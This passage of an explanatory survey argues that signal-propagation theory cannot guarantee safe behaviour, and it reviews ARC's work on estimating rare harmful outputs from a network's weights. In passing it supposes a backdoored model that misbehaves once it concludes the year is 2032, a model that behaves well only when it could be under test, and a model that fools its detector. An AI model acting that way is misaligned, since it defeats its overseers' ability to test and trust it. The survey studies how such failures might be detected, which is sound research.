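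Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, changed the architecture instead. They warn of two opposite failures: tokens can become too similar, or they can stay distinct because too little information passes between them. Their remedy adds a weighted average of earlier tokens to each layer's output. The averaging window doubles at each layer, and about 50 learned parameters control its strength. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the existing weights, and compared several versions:

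| Version | Stable rank | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.40 | 35.1% | 25.9% |
| LoRA | 1.36 | 36.0% | 28.0% |
| LoRA with Gated Attention | 1.44 | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| LoRA with added averages | 1.93 | 37.8% | 29.3% |

The version with the highest stable rank did best, but among the other versions a higher rank did not consistently go with better scores. Fine-tuning with LoRA alone lowered the rank and improved both scores. Adding Gated Attention, which multiplies attention's output by learned gates, raised the rank and reduced MMLU accuracy to about chance.

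The gains were much larger when Tao and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter model from scratch on NoLiMa. This test requires a model to find relevant information in a long text when the question does not share its wording. They trained on contexts of about 1,000 tokens and tested on contexts eight times as long. Accuracy was 83.2% with the added averages, compared with 23.8% for a standard transformer and 53.9% for the Differential Transformer, which also modifies attention. The stable rank also stayed higher at long lengths. But the averages also give information from distant tokens a new route through the network, which could improve retrieval regardless of the rank. Raising the rank by the same amount without adding such a route would show how much of the gain comes from the geometry.

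## Why good signal propagation does not guarantee good behaviour

Changing a model's token geometry can raise its average test scores, but safety often depends on how the model behaves on rare inputs that hardly affect the average. Someone who gives a model access to their files needs to know how likely it is to delete them without permission, and good signal propagation is at best indirect evidence about that.

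### What a guarantee would have to state

An alignment guarantee would state that this trained model, on the inputs it will meet, takes a specified harmful action with a probability below a stated bound. In the notation of Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, that means

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))=1\right] \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $M$ is the trained model, $D$ is the distribution of inputs, $C$ is a formal test that returns 1 if an output is harmful, and $\varepsilon$ is the bound. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) also requires a model of the world, because an output's harm often depends on what happens next. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances of this kind about the most advanced systems.

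Each part of the statement is hard to supply. The test $C$ may be wrong. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. The bound $\varepsilon$ must be very small, because a model that answers a billion requests a day and misbehaves on one in a billion will misbehave about once a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some queries produced harmful outputs only after 10,000 or more samples.

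The distribution $D$ can also change. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. The probability of harm might be one in a billion on today's inputs, but in 2032 harm would be almost certain.

A trainability result differs from this guarantee in every term:

| | Trainability result | Alignment guarantee |
|---|---|---|
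| Network | A typical draw of random weights | One particular set of trained weights |
| Inputs | Average inputs, often idealised as equally similar tokens | Everything the model will meet, including rare and hostile inputs |
| Quantity | Vector lengths, similarities and gradient sizes | Whether the output is a specified harmful action |
| Conclusion | Gradient descent can lower the loss | The probability of that action is below a stated bound |

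A trainability diagram could therefore be exactly right about every initial setting and still leave the guarantee unproven.

### The argument from averages

Suppose two models are identical except on a fraction $p$ of inputs, where one of them misbehaves. Let $s$ be any quantity that always lies between −1 and 1, such as token similarity. On the affected inputs, $s$ can change by at most 2, and elsewhere it doesn't change at all, so the two averages satisfy

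$$|\bar s_1 - \bar s_2| \le 2p .$$

If the model misbehaves on one input in a billion, the average of $s$ moves by at most two parts in a billion, which is too small to measure in practice. If $s$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 across inputs, one would need about $2.5\times10^{15}$ inputs to reduce the sampling error to that size. A theory would have to be just as precise. A calculation of average similarity that is accurate to 0.01 can't rule out misbehaviour on one input in 200.

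A single rare input would need an extremely large loss or gradient to shift the average noticeably, though this is possible in principle because neither has an upper limit. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model several times and found that the loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.008. To move the average by that much, one input in a billion would need a loss 8 million higher than usual. By comparison, the loss is only about 14 when a model gives the correct token a probability of one in a million.

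Signal-propagation theory does not establish the guarantee because it calculates averages of quantities other than $C$, usually with errors millions of times too large. The probability in the guarantee is the average of $C$, because $C$ is 0 or 1 for each input. Calculating that average directly could establish the guarantee if the error were well below $\varepsilon$. Methods that estimate rare events from a model's weights aim to do this.

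### Identical statistics, opposite behaviour

Even exact predictions of these statistics would not determine a model's behaviour, because two models can share them all and disagree on every input. Suppose a model carries out a request if the score $w\cdot h$ is positive and refuses if it is negative, where $h$ is its final representation and $w$ its last weight vector. Replacing $w$ with $-w$ leaves every activation and token similarity unchanged. The Jacobian also keeps the same singular values, because flipping a vector's sign doesn't change its length. But the model now carries out every request it used to refuse, and vice versa.

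Gaussian initialisation is equally likely to produce $w$ and $-w$, so a theory of random weights can't predict which of them training will lead to. A complete reversal would show up immediately in the loss, but by the argument from averages, one confined to rare inputs would not.

### What a bound on the Jacobian does guarantee

A bound on the Jacobian does limit what a trained model can do. If no input gives the Jacobian a singular value above $L$, moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the output by at most $Lr$. Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz bound. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how it certifies a classifier's prediction. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, no change to the input shorter than

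$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the prediction. The $\sqrt2$ allows for the winner's score falling while the runner-up's rises.

Brau and colleagues compared two image classifiers on the same picture. The ordinary one had a margin of 10.2, but a change to the picture of about 0.07 in the right direction eliminated it. The other had $L=1$, and its certificate guaranteed that no change of up to about 0.24 would alter its classification. A large margin is therefore not evidence of stability unless $L$ is known.

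Signal-propagation theory usually controls the average squared singular value of a layer, which is weaker than limiting $L$. In a layer 4,096 wide, that average can be 1 while the largest singular value is 64. Dynamical isometry limits the largest singular value too, but only for typical inputs at initialisation, whereas a certificate needs a limit that holds for every input after training.

Transformers make this especially difficult. Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz bound, because its Jacobian keeps growing with the size of its inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the attention mechanism and restricted the weights throughout training. With a bound below 10, their 145-million-parameter model predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, they needed a bound of $10^{264}$,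 which is far too large to certify anything.

That figure assumes the worst case at every layer, and the model was probably much less sensitive in practice. On one batch of text its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Such small activations are encouraging for stable training, but a guarantee has to rest on a proven bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

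A tighter bound would still leave most of the guarantee unproven. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable within a small region around one input, so a model that is confidently wrong about that input stays wrong throughout the region.

Researchers can measure the distance between texts by the number of edited tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and a certificate against replacing any one token covers about a million of them. A model also shouldn't ignore every small edit, because adding "not" to an instruction should reverse what the model does.

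Certificates also have to be computed on the finished model, because networks trained by the same method can differ widely in how robust they are. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared ten networks that differed only in their random seed. The share of inputs with certified predictions had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds were 83% apart. An earlier study of ImageNet classifiers had found a standard deviation of only 0.1% for ordinary accuracy. The certification software also needs checking. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a flawed program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images, although attacks succeeded within the certified distance.

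### Repeatable averages and unrepeatable answers

Stable training also helps safety research because, if training runs don't fail at random, researchers can change one thing at a time and attribute any difference in results to that change.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, with two exceptions, and those were the only two runs with loss spikes. This is good evidence that avoiding instability makes average performance more predictable.

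Individual answers were much less predictable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement stayed at about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training. If two models would agree on a quarter of questions by chance, a score of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about five out of eight questions.

More accurate networks can differ in the same way. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks with different training histories. After a final period of identical training, each network was wrong on about 1.5% of inputs on average, and the two networks in a pair disagreed on 2.7%, so they must have made nearly all their mistakes on different inputs. Comparing only their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

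*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models with the same data and safety training but different pretraining seeds also differed noticeably in which harmful prompts they refused.

Repeatable training can show that a safety method usually works, but not that the next model trained with it will behave well on a particular rare input.

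### Which functions a random network favours

Random-network theory comes closest to predicting behaviour when it describes the functions a network tends to compute before training. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that read seven bits and output one, which gives 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible functions. They drew random weights 100 million times, recorded which function each network computed, and measured the function's complexity by how far a compression algorithm could shorten the list of its 128 outputs.

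Any given simple function came up far more often than any given complex one. A function's probability fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity, while the number of functions of complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. For tanh networks with $\sigma_w = 1$, the two effects nearly cancelled, so a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

With $\sigma_w = 8$, deep in the chaotic phase, the bias toward simple functions was weaker. Chaos separates similar inputs, so their outputs are less likely to follow a common pattern. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the huge number of complex ones. The bias of ReLU networks barely changed with $\sigma_w$, which fits their lack of a true chaotic phase.

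The difference persisted after training. Mingard and colleagues trained networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. The chaotic networks made many more errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds of network did badly when it was very complex. Multiplying the initial probability of each complexity by the chance that functions of that complexity fit the data predicted well what training would find. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports that starting deeper in the chaotic phase also increased test errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

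Initial signal propagation is linked to the function a trained network computes, and the link is stronger in deeper networks. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) found that adding layers weakens the bias towards low-entropy functions in the chaotic phase and makes trivial functions increasingly likely in the ordered phase.

How much of the initial bias survives depends on the training method. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained nine-layer image networks with initial weight scales between 0.1 and 2.5. The table shows the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales at a batch size of 128.

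| Training method | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| Muon | 4.0 |
| SGD with a well-tuned recipe | 0.0 |

The networks trained with low-rate SGD fitted at least 99.5% of their training images at every scale of initial weights, and extending training to 5,000 epochs hardly changed the gap. These were small networks trained on CIFAR-10, but language models usually train with AdamW or similar methods, so the scale of their initial weights may have little effect on the function they learn.

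A bias towards simple functions doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In an experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), trained networks relied entirely on a simple linear feature and ignored a more complex one. Making the initial weights ten times larger or smaller didn't change this.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely can't compute some functions, such as parity (whether the number of ones is even). They define the sensitivity of an input as the number of bits that would change the output if flipped, and show that such a transformer almost surely has many inputs of zero sensitivity. Parity has none, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The exceptions occupy zero volume in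 the space of all weights, so the result is relevant to trained models as well as random ones. In experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

This theorem does not exclude functions with rare, dangerous exceptions. For example, a model that reads 30 bits might misbehave on exactly one of the roughly one billion possible inputs. Only that input and the 30 inputs that differ from it by one bit would have nonzero sensitivity.

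The bias that Mingard and colleagues measured does not rule out such a model either. Specifying the exceptional input takes about 30 extra bits. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, a network with a particular exception is about a billion times less likely than a network with none. But there are about a billion possible exceptions, so by this rough count a network with one of them is about as likely as a network with none. Training on examples that don't include the exceptional input doesn't change those odds.

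## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

A low average error rate doesn't rule out a rare, dangerous exception, so a guarantee needs an estimate of how often one particular model misbehaves. ARC is trying to calculate how often this happens from the model's weights instead of waiting for the behaviour to appear in tests. Its main method extends the recursions of signal-propagation theory and so far works well only on random networks that are much wider than they are deep.

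### Why tests miss rare failures

Suppose a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion. If its developers test it on a million random inputs, they have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a catastrophe. If they see none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million. Estimating a rate $p$ to within about 30% takes roughly $11/p$ random inputs, or 11 billion here. Training on random examples has the same weakness, because a catastrophe that never occurs during training contributes no gradient.

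Knowing how a network works can greatly reduce the computation needed for the estimate. ARC gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophic rate is $10^{-18}$. Detecting this rate by sampling outputs would take about $10^{18}$ inputs, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate each condition's rate.

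The accuracy of this estimate depends on whether the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The hard part is working out from the weights which events are independent.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that knowledge of a network's structure can always replace random sampling without loss of accuracy. Under this conjecture, every architecture has an estimator whose inputs are a network's weights, an explanation of their structure and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The estimator would take about as long as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. Its squared error would be at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling would achieve in that time. The explanation can't be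 much longer than the list of weights.

An explanation could score well just by stating the answer. To prevent this, ARC tests the estimator on a question drawn at random from a large family and judges it by its average error over that family.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it must deduce the average from the network's structure, without ever assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input, a crude analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and the network returns 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no better explanation would give $100/2^{100}$, or almost zero. This caution makes sense for a model that may have learned to behave well whenever it could be under test, though it looks perverse for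 an ordinary network.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, estimates from a million samples have a typical error of about 32 in a billion, while always answering zero gives an error of only one in a billion. ARC hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure it can use.

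The evidence for the principle comes from problems with random parameters. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes estimators that are competitive with sampling on several of these problems, including counting the solutions of a random logical formula.

ARC had also conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. With $N$ samples, the squared error of sampling falls as $1/N$, and the sum of $1/N$ over all $N$ is infinite. This stronger conjecture required the corresponding sum for the mechanistic estimator to be finite, which takes only a logarithmic speed-up. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean.

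The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and they think it gives only a small reason to doubt the principle. But they had hoped that a strict advantage over sampling could stand in for the missing definition of "mechanistic", since AI systems are much better at searching for a formal property than for a vague one. That hope has mostly gone because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly, often have the same advantage without being mechanistic.

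### One network instead of all of them

The variance recursion fixes an input and averages over random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the weights of one network and averages over random inputs. Physicists call an average over networks "annealed" and an average for one fixed network "quenched".

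The difference is large even in a simple ReLU network with one wide hidden layer, no biases, weights of variance $2/n$ and Gaussian inputs, where $n$ is the width. Averaged over all such networks, every output is zero, because positive and negative output weights are equally likely. In a single network, however, an output's average over inputs is typically about 0.8 above or below zero. Mean-field theory can predict this typical size, but calculating that the seventh output of a particular network averages, say, −1.1 requires that network's weights.

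### Cumulant propagation step by step

Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants describe relationships among three neurons that can't be seen by looking at them in pairs, and higher orders do the same for larger groups. In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so the higher ones measure how far the activations are from Gaussian.

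Cumulant propagation tracks all cumulants up to a chosen order $K$ through the network. It starts from the inputs, which have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlations. The cumulants after multiplication by a weight matrix $W$ can be computed exactly. For example, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^\top$, and a third-order cumulant gains three factors of $W$.

The activation function is harder, because it turns Gaussian values into non-Gaussian ones. Wu and colleagues approximate it by a sum of polynomials suited to the Gaussian distribution, called Hermite polynomials. For Gaussian pre-activations $Z_i$ and $Z_j$, this gives

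$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)] = \sum_{k\ge1}\frac{1}{k!}\,a_{k,i}\,a_{k,j}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k ,$$

where $a_{k,i}$ is in effect the average $k$-th derivative of $\phi$ over the values of neuron $i$. When the pre-activations are not Gaussian, a longer formula adds terms for their higher cumulants.

Suppose the first layer of a network with two inputs produces two pre-activations with variance 1 and covariance 0.6. After ReLU, each has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and their covariance is 0.18. A neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.32. What is its average output after a second ReLU?

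| Method | Average output |
|---|---|
| Means and covariances only | 0.227 |
| Adding the fourth cumulant | 0.206 |
| Exact answer | 0.178 |

The first estimate treats the difference as Gaussian, but the difference is exactly zero about a third of the time, when both ReLUs are off. Including the fourth cumulant partly corrects for this (the third is zero by symmetry). In a wide layer, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms instead of two, so its distribution is much closer to Gaussian and the corrections are smaller.

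Width also makes it safe to truncate the sum for pairs of different neurons, because their covariance is typically about $1/\sqrt n$. At width 256 that is 0.06, and its fourth power is about 0.000015. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues handle cumulants that repeat a neuron separately and more accurately. They also track one extra number when $K$ is odd. With these adjustments, the squared error falls as $1/n^K$. Without them, widening the network no longer reduced the error, which Wu and colleagues had predicted from their analysis.

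### How much faster than sampling

A forward pass through a network of width $n$ takes time proportional to $n^2$. Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ passes to reduce the squared error to $\varepsilon^2$, so its total time is proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes only about $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster by a factor of $n$, because it stores the largest table of cumulants in a compressed form. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, a fixed depth, and squared errors no larger than about $1/n^2$.

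They tested the algorithm on random ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With 4 hidden layers, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With 8, it began to lose to sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

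These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the pre-activation exceeds 3, so that the average output became the probability of passing the test. The computation they allowed was enough to sample 5,695 inputs, which is too few to estimate probabilities much below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, or about two in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit.

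This method calculates the probability of rare behaviour from the weights, and it improves relative to sampling as the behaviour gets rarer. It does not yet give a bound, because the error is averaged over many random networks and could be larger for any one of them. The 30% error is also for a probability of two in a million, far above the one-in-a-billion rates that matter for a widely used model.

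### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Depth is the method's main weakness on random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $n$ is the width. The same depth-to-width ratio governs other finite-width corrections.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to do better. Contestants submitted programs that estimate the average activations of random ReLU networks from their weights. A program's score was its squared error in the last layer, multiplied by a factor that rewarded using less than the full computing budget. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, though *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

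| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $100,000 |

Phase 1 went against that expectation. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that its best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The documented entries show how large the gap was. The scores below come from *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) and *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey written with help from a language model.

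| Phase 1 method | Score in units of $10^{-7}$ (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Team Puffi, improved cumulant propagation | 16.5 |
| Ordinary random sampling | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard, evenly spread inputs | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi, evenly spread inputs with a cumulant correction | 0.9 |

The sampling entries gained much of their advantage by choosing inputs carefully. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so only the direction of an input matters. Several teams used a fixed set of about 66,000 directions that cover the sphere very evenly. According to jamesrahenry, the participant kaileh57 used signal-propagation theory's recursion for the similarity between inputs to prove that, at infinite width, no other fixed set of the same size with non-negative weights could do more than about 0.02% better.

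Mechanistic ideas were still useful as a supplement to sampling. Team Puffi calculated the averages at the ninth layer from cumulants and used their difference from the sampled averages there to correct the final estimate, which cut the error by 17.6%. In a test on 30 networks, the team's purely mechanistic entry had about half the squared error of Wu and colleagues' fourth-order method after 32 layers, though still eight times that of the evenly spread inputs.

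The winning Phase 1 methods are not fully known. The two best scores on the public leaderboard were lower than any published technique could explain, and the organisers removed both entries in a final rescoring.

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods would be more competitive, using the same depth-to-width ratio as Wu and colleagues' 4-layer test. On the public leaderboard in September, an entry that tracked third cumulants and part of the fourth was nearly as accurate as the leaders but used more computation. Submissions closed on 17 October, with winners due on 15 November. The final ranking uses new networks, so it may differ from the public leaderboard. A separate $20,000 prize goes to the best algorithmic idea, and the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state a preference for mechanistic methods.

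Phase 1 shows that the best known mechanistic estimator performs worse than sampling on random networks with a depth-to-width ratio of 1/8, even though random networks are the easy case. This does not refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that a good enough mechanistic estimator exists.

### From random weights to trained ones

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants hold most of the information. Training can change this. Suppose three neurons each take the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, and training makes the third equal to the product of the other two. All three means are zero and no two neurons are correlated, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances would give a probability of 1/8 that all three are 1. The true probability is 1/4.

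Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this case. If the pattern involved 20 neurons, the estimator would need a cumulant of order 20, and a layer of width 256 has about $10^{30}$ different ones. That is too many to track, so the estimator would need other information to identify the right one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to supply these pointers in the form of "advice". A second program would run alongside training and update the advice after every gradient step to record the higher-order relationships that step had created. The estimator would then take the trained weights and the advice as inputs. ARC thinks the second program could run in about the same time as training, which would double the total computation. Developers could then train the model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe had occurred in testing.

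Estimating a network's behaviour may require watching its training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does on the inputs they try. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives this as the reason for recording structure as it forms during training.

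The proposal has several unsolved problems, and the most basic is that nobody has made it work. According to the same account, ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. One idea is for the advice to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but ARC does not think this works quite as stated.

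The estimator also can't check the advice. Suppose a training program tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. A program that watched the search could report this, but there may be no short proof of it, so the estimator would have to use the report without verifying it. ARC accepts this because it aims to guarantee accuracy on average over the randomness of training. That is weaker than a guarantee about the one model a company releases, since models trained in the same way can behave differently.

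Another difficulty is that no formula describes the requests people send to a chatbot, so any estimator has to learn about them from samples. The Alignment Research Center researcher argues that this is safe, because training may have shaped a model to fool its developers but has not shaped the world to do so. The argument is convincing for ordinary requests but less so for attackers, who choose inputs to fool the model and may send ones that no one has sent before.

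The experiments on trained language models that come closest to ARC's goal were done earlier, with simpler methods. Wu and Hilton used importance sampling and activation extrapolation to estimate how often a particular unlikely token would be the highest-scoring output of small transformers with 1 to 4 layers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, draws them more often than they naturally occur, and gives them less weight to correct for this. If a trigger word appears in one text in a million but in half of the chosen texts, each chosen text that contains it counts as 1/500,000 of a text. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's output scores on ordinary inputs and extends it to rarer values. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

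However, importance sampling can only count failures that the search finds. ARC imagines a model that misbehaves when its input contains the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number that no one knows how to factorise. No practical search would find that input, but analysing the weights might still reveal that the model was checking for it.

### Whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation

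The approach assumes that short, useful explanations exist. ARC bases this assumption on its no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a network does something that would be extremely unlikely for a random one, some structure in its weights must account for it. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is a precise version of this principle. It holds that there is a fast checking program that accepts every network with the surprising property when given the right short explanation, but rejects almost all random networks whatever explanation it is given.

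To call a property surprising, one needs to know how likely it is in a random network. A network that reads 20 bits has about a million possible inputs. If its outputs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all of them are positive would be about $10^{-316{,}000}$. In a deep random ReLU network, though, the representations of different inputs converge, and so do the outputs. As the similarity approaches 1, the chance that all the outputs are positive approaches one half, so this property would not be surprising.

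In *Wide neural networks as a baseline for the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when a wide random network avoids this convergence. With a natural choice of initial settings, its outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. Tanh meets these conditions, as does ReLU with a suitable constant subtracted, but ordinary ReLU does not.

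In the similarity recursion, an activation function with a non-zero average adds the same constant to every input's signal, which makes the signals more alike at every layer. Without that constant, a nonlinear function weakens any positive similarity. A similarity of 0.5 between two inputs rises to 0.90 after ten layers of ordinary ReLU, but falls to 0.05 if the average is subtracted and the weights are rescaled to keep the variance fixed.

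With a million outputs, even small correlations can greatly change the chance that all of them are positive. If every pair of outputs kept a correlation of 0.05, that chance would be around $10^{-80}$, compared with $10^{-316{,}000}$ for independent outputs. It would still be far too small to attribute to luck, so the network would remain a good test case for the conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson propose these networks as a baseline but do not prove the conjecture for them. Averaging over all random networks is the right calculation for this purpose because it shows which behaviours of a particular network need explaining.
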